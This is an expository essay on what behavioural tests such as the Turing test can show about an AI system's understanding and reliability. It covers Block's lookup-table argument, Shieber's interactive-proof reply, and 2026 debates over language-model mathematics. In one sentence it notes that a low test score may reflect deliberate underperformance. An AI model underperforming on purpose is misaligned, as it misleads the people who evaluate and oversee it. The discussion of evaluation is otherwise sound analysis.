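# What behavioural tests can show about an AI system's understanding and reliability

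## What a behavioural test is and what it is meant to show

A behavioural test scores a system by its outputs, without looking at how the system produces them. Examples include a set of exam questions, a record of chess results and a conversation with a judge. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) this way usually want to learn whether the system understands what it is doing or whether they can rely on it. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test in the field.

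### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and then dropped it. Answering it would have required definitions of "machine" and "think", and if these followed ordinary usage, the answer would depend on an opinion poll, which he called absurd. Ordinary usage also made "thinking machine" close to a contradiction in terms. The Turing scholar Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes an Oxford dictionary of the time that contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will.

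Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players, who sit apart and exchange typed messages. At first, a man and a woman answer questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* follows the usual reading, in which the machine has to pass for a human being and the other player's sex does not matter.

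In Turing's test, the interrogator and respondent communicate by typing, so the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, and may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, an addition and a chess endgame. The respondent spends half a minute on the addition and gets it wrong by a hundred.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He meant these figures as a prediction, but later readers have often treated them as the pass mark. In 2014, some people announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it fooled 33% of the judges in a competition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a tester can change the length of the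 conversation and the error rate, and a long session with skilled questioners is a much harder test than five minutes with a casual one.

Turing answered nine objections, and the one from consciousness bears most directly on what passing the test can show. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, no one could be sure that other people think, but in practice we keep to a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

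Turing then asked what Jefferson would make of a machine that could defend its sonnet in an oral examination. His imagined examiner asks whether the poem could have compared someone to a spring day instead of a summer's day. The machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Examiners use this kind of questioning to tell a student who understands from one who has learnt the answers "parrot fashion". A recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not answer such questions. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but said that nobody needs to solve it before answering his question.

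### Whether Turing meant anyone to run the test

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment, not a practical one. Part of the evidence is that Turing's text gives no single protocol. The contestants are variously a man and a woman, a machine and a woman, a machine and a man, or two machines, and Turing never says how many interrogators a trial would need. When he asks why the experiment should not be tried straight away, his short answer is that he is asking about "imaginable computers", not those then available.

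The rest of the case comes from arguments in 1949. Turing had been content to use chess to test machine intelligence. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be specified, and Jefferson held that speech is what sets human intelligence apart. Jefferson had also imagined a mechanical tortoise next to a real one, which would soon find its companion puzzling. On Gonçalves's account, Turing chose conversation and placed a human player beside the machine as concessions to these critics. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading passages of the paper aloud with a giggle, and described the paper as "propaganda" more than a contribution to philosophy.

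Gonçalves traces the later practical contests to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In 1966 Weizenbaum described people's responses to ELIZA, a simple program with scripted psychological prompts, as a striking form of Turing's test. From the early 1990s, an annual competition called the Loebner Prize rewarded similar programs. Turing had ruled them out in a 1951 lecture, where he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it built itself into a form somebody had planned in advance.

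One passage does not fit this reading well. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes "doing the experiment" to mean building a learning machine that could hold such a conversation. That is possible, but the literal meaning, running the test, fits at least as well, and a forecast with a time limit and an error rate looks like something a person could check. Gonçalves also writes that language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) now pass the test, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can run it. His evidence is strong against treating any one protocol as the true Turing test, but weaker against running tests of this kind at all.

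Whatever Turing intended, researchers continued to judge machines by their behaviour. Those who founded AI as a field in the 1950s defined its problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Similarly, according to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), language research has mostly studied "understanding" as the ability to perform tasks that people believe require it.

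### Two inferences from a pass

When a system passes a behavioural test, people tend to draw two conclusions, often together. The first is that the system has an inner ability, an understanding of what the questions are about. The second is that it will also answer questions correctly when it hasn't been tested on them. These conclusions need different support, and either can be true without the other. A pocket calculator is reliable at arithmetic, though few people would say it understands numbers, while a good mathematician does understand them and still makes sign errors.

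**Understanding**, the inner ability that a behavioural test may be used to infer, means grasping the rule or meaning behind a task. People disagree about whether it is a matter of behaviour, inner process or both. In a standard psychological test, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is away. A child who correctly says that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard seems to be keeping track of what Maxi believes. But as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a language model can give the same answer because it was trained on the story and its solution, or because it follows some surface pattern in the wording. Such a surface pattern is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on a test without the ability the test was meant to measure.

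Failure is also ambiguous. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, what a person or system does with it on a given occasion. A child may fail the Maxi test because she does not understand how the question is worded. A language model that has not been trained to follow instructions may assign the higher probability to the right completion of the story but be unable to answer in the required format. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that a low score on a clinical memory test can reflect a bad memory, but also poor concentration that day, refusal to engage, or deliberate underperformance. Turing likewise accepted that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thought in a way very unlike a man's, so he drew no conclusion from a loss.

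The inference to untested inputs concerns **reliability**, meaning how rarely a system fails on the inputs it will receive in use. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use the engineering definition: a system is reliable if people can count on it to do its job for a given length of time under given working conditions. A claim that a system is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the period and the conditions. They add that average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures only what a system is capable of.

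Two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks step by step, can have the same average success rate but differ in how predictable they are. Suppose each agent attempts every task many times and succeeds half the time overall. One always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of success on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. A user can work around the first agent's failures by not giving it the tasks it fails. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on measures like this and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

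Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. He was arguing against the view that enough observation would reveal the laws behind any machine's behaviour, but the example also applies to behavioural tests of AI. Observed outputs support a prediction about untested inputs only with a further assumption about what produces them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names two such assumptions for benchmarks: that the model did not train on the test questions, and that it learned the concepts the test is about. The second is a claim about understanding, which is one reason people conflate predicting a system's behaviour with inferring that it understands.

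How well a test predicts a system's performance on untested inputs depends on which inputs those are. *Average-case* performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and *worst-case* performance is how well it does on the inputs hardest for it. A system that fails on one input in ten thousand has about a 90% chance of answering a thousand randomly chosen questions without an error. An error-free result is a fair guide to how the system will perform for later users if their inputs resemble those in the test. It is a poor guide if one of those users is an adversary (a person or program that searches for inputs on which the system fails), because an adversary that finds such an input can send it every time.

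### How much a pass is worth

It is more useful to treat a pass on a behavioural test as evidence of a property than as proof of it. A pass is evidence only to the extent that systems without the property would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours this reading of the Turing test, in which a pass raises the probability that the machine is intelligent by an amount that depends on how demanding the test was. Philosophers who attack the test often treat a pass as a logical proof of intelligence, which a single imaginable exception would refute. Their usual example is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready answer.

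Probability theory makes the rule exact. The chance that a system has the property, before the test, is the *prior*, and the chance after it is the *posterior*. In the form of odds,

posterior odds = prior odds × (pass rate of systems with the property ÷ pass rate of systems without it).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) attributes to the statistician Richard Royall the view that evidence is simply such a ratio. If the two pass rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a pass should not change our opinion, however impressive the performance looked.

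Now put in numbers. Let the prior be 50%, and let 95% of the systems that have the property pass.

| Pass rate of systems without the property | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1.2 | about 54% | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 5% |

Capable systems are equally likely to pass either test, so the tests differ only in how often other systems pass. A pass on the lenient test raises the estimate by four points and a fail lowers it by thirty, so it is fairly good at ruling systems out and nearly useless for ruling them in. The final estimate also depends on the prior. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 68% after a pass on the strict test.

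Repeating a lenient test is of limited help. Ten independent passes would raise the 54% to about 85%, but the passes are independent only if systems without the property pass by luck each time. If those systems pass because of a shortcut, the same shortcut will work on every repeat, and the tenth pass adds almost nothing to the first. A different test on which the shortcut fails is more useful. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* similarly requires an investigator to rule out every other way of producing a psychological score, using a separate indicator for each. For a language model, the first alternative to rule out is extrapolation from its training text.

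The ratio can also mislead when someone has chosen which result to report. If a developer runs the strict test on twenty systems that all lack the property, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and a report of that one alone would look like strong evidence. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a stricter standard, called severity. As *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) summarises it, a result is poor evidence for a claim if the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim, and good evidence if the method was highly capable of finding them and found few or none. *Phantom Evidence* accordingly holds that a large ratio does not show that a claim passed a severe test unless it comes with an account of how the result was selected.

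Estimating how often systems that lack understanding would pass a test requires an idea of what lacking understanding would look like. There are three views on this. One is that good enough behaviour under wide enough questioning is evidence of understanding, in machines as in other people. Another is that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers, so correct answers alone cannot establish whether the system understands. The third is that a pass counts as evidence only if the test could have exposed a shallow solution, such as memorised answers or a shortcut.

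## The case that good enough behaviour is evidence of understanding

People judge whether others understand something by their behaviour, without looking at their brains. A teacher who hears a pupil explain long division and sees the pupil solve a problem or two concludes that the pupil understands it. Those who accept good behaviour as evidence of understanding argue that machines should be judged by the same standard.

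### The parity argument

We credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do. If a machine says and does the same things, we should conclude that it understands too, unless it differs from people in some way relevant to understanding. Anyone who accepts this evidence for people but not for machines should therefore say what that difference is.

Shieber (2004), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the Turing test, compares this reasoning with measuring length. You can check whether a stick is a metre long by laying it beside something you already accept as a metre long, and you can likewise check whether a machine is intelligent by comparing it with a person, whom you already accept as intelligent. Everyone agrees which property of a metre stick matters, but people disagree about which property to compare when testing for intelligence. Turing chose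 verbal behaviour, as Descartes had done three centuries earlier when he looked for what separates people from animals.

The parity argument puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, but it doesn't show that any machine understands anything. A sceptic can fairly answer that we have more evidence than behaviour in the case of other people, because they have brains like our own. Still, behaviour can outweigh what we know about someone's brain. A pupil who recites the rule for long division but can't divide 91 by 7 hasn't understood it, however normal his brain is. Behaviour is therefore evidence about understanding in its own right, though this leaves open how strong that evidence is when it comes from something without a brain.

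### Why an open conversation is hard to fake

In 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test, arguing that it is demanding as long as the judge may ask anything. He assumed that no machine could pass such a test unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. Shieber likewise calls the open-ended format crucial because it lets the judge draw on any area of human experience.

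The choice of subject matters because a program that relies on prepared answers is unlikely to have one for every question. Suppose a program understands nothing but has good answers ready for 90% of the questions people might ask. If a judge asks 20 questions on unrelated subjects, the program has about a 12% chance of answering them all well. With 50 questions, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Follow-up questions are harder to prepare for, since a good reply depends on what both sides have already said. If a judge has ten plausible questions to choose from at each turn, there are 10²⁰ possible conversations of 20 turns. A lookup table with a reply for every one of them is conceivable but too large to build.

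By contrast, a program with good answers to 99.9% of questions would get through 50 of them about 95% of the time. No program in 1985 came near that accuracy. Today's language models have trained on a large part of what people have written, so an ordinary conversation is a weaker test for them than it was for the programs Dennett knew. To make the test severe again, the judge has to find questions whose answers aren't in the training text.

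Philosophers who favour the test disagree about how much a pass would establish. According to Shieber, Dennett thinks it is sound to infer intelligence from a pass, while James Moor, writing in 1976, treats a pass only as a convincing source of evidence. Moor's more modest claim is easier to defend.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to current language models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, where they argue in the journal *Nature* that these models have general intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that we judge other people's understanding by how they act, talk and solve problems, not by examining their brains. They think that one test can't settle the matter, but that the evidence from many adds up.

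This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. A doctor reasons this way when diagnosing a particular infection from a rash, a fever and a recent trip abroad. None of these facts proves the diagnosis, but no other illness fits all three as well.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, where the four work, describes what they count as evidence. They look for breadth, meaning ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each field. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike way of thinking. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

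- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one Turing test, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal results in olympiads, problem solving at doctoral level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the Turing-test and expert tiers. They didn't think a model had to reach the superhuman tier to count as generally intelligent, because we call people generally intelligent on much weaker evidence and very few people ever make a revolutionary discovery.

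### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Within ten months AI systems had reached the superhuman tier in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and that it made progress on 372 of them and fully solved 63% of those. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Most of the rest were general proofs.

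Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) simplifies it to the claim that the number of primes up to n never differs from a certain estimate by much more than the square root of n. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that by the next day volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and had run it through several independent checkers.

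These results bear most directly on the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. According to Johnson, the charge includes the prediction that such models must fail on truly new problems. That prediction turned out to be false in mathematics, because nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to repeat. Aaronson makes fun of the parrot label in his title.

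If "recombining" covers the work behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the word no longer separates a system that lacks understanding from one that has it, because human mathematicians also build proofs from existing methods. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A critic might still call that recombination on a huge scale, while dropping the prediction that recombining limits what a system can do.

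Another possible explanation is selection. If a company tries thousands of problems and announces its successes, those may be the problems that happen to suit its model. This is a reasonable worry about the October release, in which the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. It applies much less to the Riemann result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

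It is harder to say whose ability the Riemann proof demonstrates. Torres reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus goes further and attributes the proof to a brilliant human partner and special-purpose tools rather than general intelligence. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do by itself, though the Riemann proof better shows how difficult a problem a model can help to solve. However, outsiders can examine the October work only to a limited extent, because by Leech and colleagues' count OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

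A correct proof is also not quite the same as an understood one. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but not that the formal theorem is the one people care about. Five experts found this problem in another OpenAI result, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed those too. Passing a harder test that someone else devised is good evidence of ability, just as a student's answer to an unexpected question is.

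Much of that questioning has yet to happen for the Riemann proof. Alpöge released no paper with it, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. By the standard of Turing's oral examination, a model would best show that it understands the proof by explaining why the proof works, shortening it, and saying which parts would fail if one of its assumptions changed.

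### Whether "general intelligence" changes meaning

Some commenters at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, accept behaviour as evidence but still dispute the argument. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They answer the objection that language models have no bodies by calling the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. They say that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Story replies that a definition in terms of human tasks is already anthropocentric, and that some of those tasks, such as controlling one's movements, need a body. He concludes that the alien might be intelligent without having general intelligence as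 defined.

Will Conner made a related complaint, that the examples concern intelligence while the conclusion concerns *general* intelligence. He also thought it unfair to compare Hawking with a brain in a vat, since Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative throughout his life. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a different slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history in the AI industry.

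The best way to remove the inconsistency is to drop the definition based on human tasks and keep the one based on breadth and depth. People are then only the clearest example of general intelligence, and an entity can have it while lacking some human skills, just as people lack an octopus's ability to control eight arms independently. But this also narrows the claim to what the evidence supports, which is broad and deep competence at tasks that people can set and answer in text, not the ability to do almost everything a human mind does. This matters little for the question of understanding, because whether a system understands a proof or a story doesn't depend on whether it could also catch a ball.

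### Whether agency matters

Conner's other objection is harder to answer. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't set goals independently, but they deny that intelligence requires it. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when somebody asks. Conner says he would expect more argument than this from a student. He has a point, because the example assumes that the oracle is intelligent, and someone who thinks intelligence requires goals won't agree.

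A better reply separates the goals a system chooses for itself from the intermediate goals it needs to complete a task. To prove a theorem from a single prompt, a model has to decide which smaller results to try, notice when one fails, and choose another. In doing so, it forms and revises goals in a new situation, even though someone else chose the theorem. Theorem proving also partly answers Conner's point about bodies, that intelligence may require adapting to feedback from an environment. A model working with Lean gets such feedback without a body, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

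The remaining part of the objection is that models don't decide for themselves what is worth doing. That might be a reason not to call them intelligent, but it is a weak reason to deny that they understand. An accountant who works only on the files her clients bring her can still understand tax law.

### Errors, slow learning and world models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which people call hallucination. Chen and colleagues reply that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi answers at Daily Nous that the two kinds of error differ because a model errs by picking the wrong statistical association, so it can make mistakes that no person would. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her actual errors would probably match those limits.

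As a point about reliability, this is compatible with understanding, since a system can grasp a subject and still be hard to rely on. But it weakens the comparison with people. When a student answers ten questions well, a teacher assumes he won't get a much easier one absurdly wrong, because students who know that much seldom do. If a model's errors follow a different pattern, the same ten answers are weaker evidence of how it will answer the next question.

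Freschi also objects to the reply about learning. Models need far more examples than children do, and Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of the master's play, but the amount of training text matters because the more a system has read, the more likely it is that a good answer came from something close to the question. Slow learning doesn't rule out understanding, but a tester needs more novel questions to detect it.

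Some critics say that language models lack a world model, the internal representation of their surroundings that understanding requires. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can predict how things would turn out under other conditions. This defines a world model by what a system can do, so critics who care about what is inside the system have no reason to accept it. Ali Hasan says in the same discussion that the reply conflicts with John Searle's argument that a program could produce the right answers without understanding, and that the article doesn't address the conflict.

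The position is stronger if it treats such predictions as evidence of a world model rather than defining a world model as the ability to make them. Suppose a tester asks what happens to a glass of water when somebody tilts the table, then changes the water to ice, the table to a ship's deck and the glass to a sealed bottle. A system that gets every variation right probably represents something about liquids and containers, because a system that relied on remembered sentences would eventually get one wrong.

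### What the position has to show

The argument from behaviour to understanding is an inference to the best explanation, so it works only if no rival explanation predicts the same behaviour as well as understanding does. Maudlin, who also commented at Daily Nous, agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour in this way, but thinks the inference fails for computers because of what we know about how they work.

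Some rival explanations make testable predictions. If a system relies on remembered answers, it should do worse on problems written after its training. If it relies on a shortcut in the wording, it should fail when someone rewrites the question without changing the right answer. If a human partner supplies the insight, it should do much worse without the partner. Each time the predicted failure doesn't appear, understanding becomes a better explanation by comparison. The autumn's results have weakened the remembered-answers explanation, at least in mathematics, and the single-prompt results are strong evidence against the idea that a human partner is always needed.

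Asking more questions can't rule out one rival explanation. A system might behave correctly on every question anyone could ask, but by a process that critics would refuse to call understanding. A defender of the position therefore has to argue either that such a process would be a form of understanding, or that nothing without understanding could behave so well.

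## The case that understanding depends on how the behaviour is produced

When we learn that a student copied his exam answers from a neighbour, we stop crediting him with understanding the subject, although his answers haven't changed. Some philosophers think a machine's understanding also depends partly on how it produces its answers. On their view, two systems could give identical answers to every question anyone might ask, even though only one of them understands.

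The philosopher Block (1981) made the best-known argument for this view, which he named psychologism, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The argument relies mostly on a thought experiment about one machine.

### Block's improved definition of intelligence

Block first improved the behavioural definition of intelligence so that he wouldn't be attacking a weak version of it. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. The crudest definition says that a system is intelligent if it passes a Turing test. This treats the test as infallible, although a machine could pass by luck or fail for some irrelevant reason. Block therefore changed the definition to require a *disposition* to pass, which a system can have even if it fails a particular test, or lack even if it passes one.

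A judge still decides who passes, and some judges would reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical, while others are easily fooled. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines. Block didn't want intelligence to depend on how gullible people are, so he removed the judge. He granted, for the sake of argument, that a "sensible" reply could be defined in purely behavioural terms.

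His last repair was to replace the disposition with a *capacity*. A paralysed person can't reply and a person playing dumb chooses not to, but both have the capacity. In the final definition, intelligence (or at least conversational intelligence) is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This includes questions that no judge ever thinks of asking.

This version survives the usual objections to behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states are just ways of behaving or tendencies to behave. A good actor can fake pain without feeling any, which is enough to refute a behavioural definition of pain. It is much harder to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without having it, but Block designed his machine to do so.

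### The machine that stores every conversation

Typing speed and the number of characters on a keyboard are limited, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In Block's thought experiment, an enormous team goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's replies are always sensible. For consistency, the team writes the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. It then records the collection on tape.

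When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out its fourth, and so on for the rest of the hour. In a smaller version, the team stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, so the conversations form a branching tree.

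The machine meets the definition, because it would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but it only matches text against a list. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in the replies is the programmers'. If the machine makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun beforehand. He concludes that a capacity for sensible replies isn't enough for intelligence, and that how a system arrives at them also matters.

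Block compares the machine to a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so his brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block accepts that a machine could have intelligence of its own. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, the intelligence would belong to the machine rather than its programmers, just as a clever child's intelligence is her own, however much her parents did to produce it. He also accepts that an intelligent machine could work differently from us. If we traded with Martians, read their journals and enjoyed their films, and then found that their minds ran on quite different principles, he thinks it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. But he claims that some processes, such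 as looking up a stored reply, are too simple to count as intelligent because they lack "richness" of information processing. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

Block's argument therefore rules out understanding in only one kind of machine, the lookup table. A critic who uses it to conclude that a particular language model doesn't understand also needs the premise that the model works enough like a lookup table for the same conclusion to apply.

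### The size of the table

If the judge can choose from 1,000 inputs at each turn and the conversation lasts 30 turns, even the leaner version of the table has to cover 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations. That is about ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰.

A thousand inputs is also far too few. Block guessed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test would use about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist McDermott (2013) estimates that a judge who can type up to 500 characters of roughly ordinary English has about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn.

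### Shieber's reply

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's argument that, because a lookup machine is conceivable, passing a Turing test can't logically guarantee intelligence, and the definition needs a further condition on how the machine works. Shieber proposes that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A lookup table fails this condition because every extra turn multiplies its size. Shieber then argues that a tester can check the condition by conversation alone, provided we accept a statistical conclusion instead of a logical one.

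He takes the method from computer science. In an ordinary proof, someone shows you all the steps and you check them. In an *interactive proof*, a prover answers a verifier's random questions, which he could answer reliably only if his claim were true. Suppose he claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures, rather than being the same network drawn twice. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles the drawing and asks which network it came from. The prover can tell if the structures differ, but has to guess if they are the same, because the scrambled drawing then contains no clue. A guesser would get 20 questions in a row right about once in a million attempts. The verifier can never be certain, but she can make the risk of error as small as she likes by asking more questions.

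In a Turing test, the judge needs to infer from the conversations she has had how the machine would do in those she hasn't. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch on it. If 75 out of 100 darts hit red, the patch almost certainly covers more than half of the board. Now let the board stand for every possible sequence of remarks, and the red patch for those that the machine would answer sensibly. Shieber credits a machine with a general capacity if its patch covers more than half of the board, and sets the pass mark at 75% of k randomly chosen sequences. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than

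e^(−k/16),

which comes to about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

This establishes the capacity but not yet the limit on storage. For that, Shieber asks how long a conversation has to be before a table that covered a fixed share of the possibilities would no longer fit in the universe. He is deliberately generous to the table:

- The smallest region that could store one bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, because any attempt to store information more finely would create a black hole. This allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre.
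- The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
- A table of that size can handle conversations that contain about log₂(10²⁰⁰) bits of information, or roughly 670.
- English carries about one bit per character, because readers can predict much of it from what came before. The limit is therefore about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute.

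The result hardly depends on the physics. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or four minutes of talk.

Shieber later lowered the estimate further. A table as big as the universe would be useless in a conversation because a reply from the far end would take billions of years to arrive. In the calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), the original method gives a limit of 36.6 seconds. If replies also have to arrive before the test ends, the limit drops to about 27 seconds and no longer depends on the size of the universe. It is about 18 seconds if a region's surface area, rather than its volume, limits how much information it can hold, as work on quantum gravity suggests. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

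The method has two conditions that are easy to break in practice. First, the judge has to draw her questions from the whole range and keep them secret. If she asks only about topics that she knows the builders have prepared, her questions cover only part of that range. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and points out that a reader who didn't choose the questions can't tell its transcript from that of an honest test. Second, the tests have to be separate. A six-line program can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with his grandmasters.

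If those conditions are met, the argument rules out only memorised conversations, as Shieber says. The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a model takes up 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte. A table of that size could cover conversations of about 43 characters, or nine words. If the model talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses, it cannot be looking up whole conversations. It may still depend on memorised fragments and shortcuts, which take up far less space.

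### Whether the size matters

Block had already answered the objection from size in 1981, arguing that the machine need only be logically possible. The behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence *is*, so it has to hold in every case we can coherently describe. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, "having kidneys" is a bad definition of "having a heart", because we can imagine an animal with one and not the other.

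Block added that the table might even be physically possible in a region where matter was infinitely divisible. Shieber replied that the limit on information holds however finely matter can be divided. Current physics supports Shieber, but Block's main answer doesn't depend on this point.

Dennett had suggested a repair much like Shieber's, in which the system must produce its sensible replies without its search growing exponentially. Block thought this conceded the argument, because the new definition includes a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber's definition also includes such a condition, but he and Block disagree about whether a judge can detect it from outside.

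Block is right not to define intelligence as good conversation, since the two are different things even if they always occur together. Shieber is right that passing a long, open test is still evidence of intelligence, because lookup tables would practically never pass one. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, observes that some differences of quantity are so large that we have to treat them as differences of kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. Anyone judging a real machine can therefore ignore lookup tables, but still has to consider other processes that lack understanding and might be small enough to build.

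### Whether the table would be unintelligent

Block and Shieber agree that the table itself wouldn't think. McDermott is less sure, and he first questions where its entries would come from.

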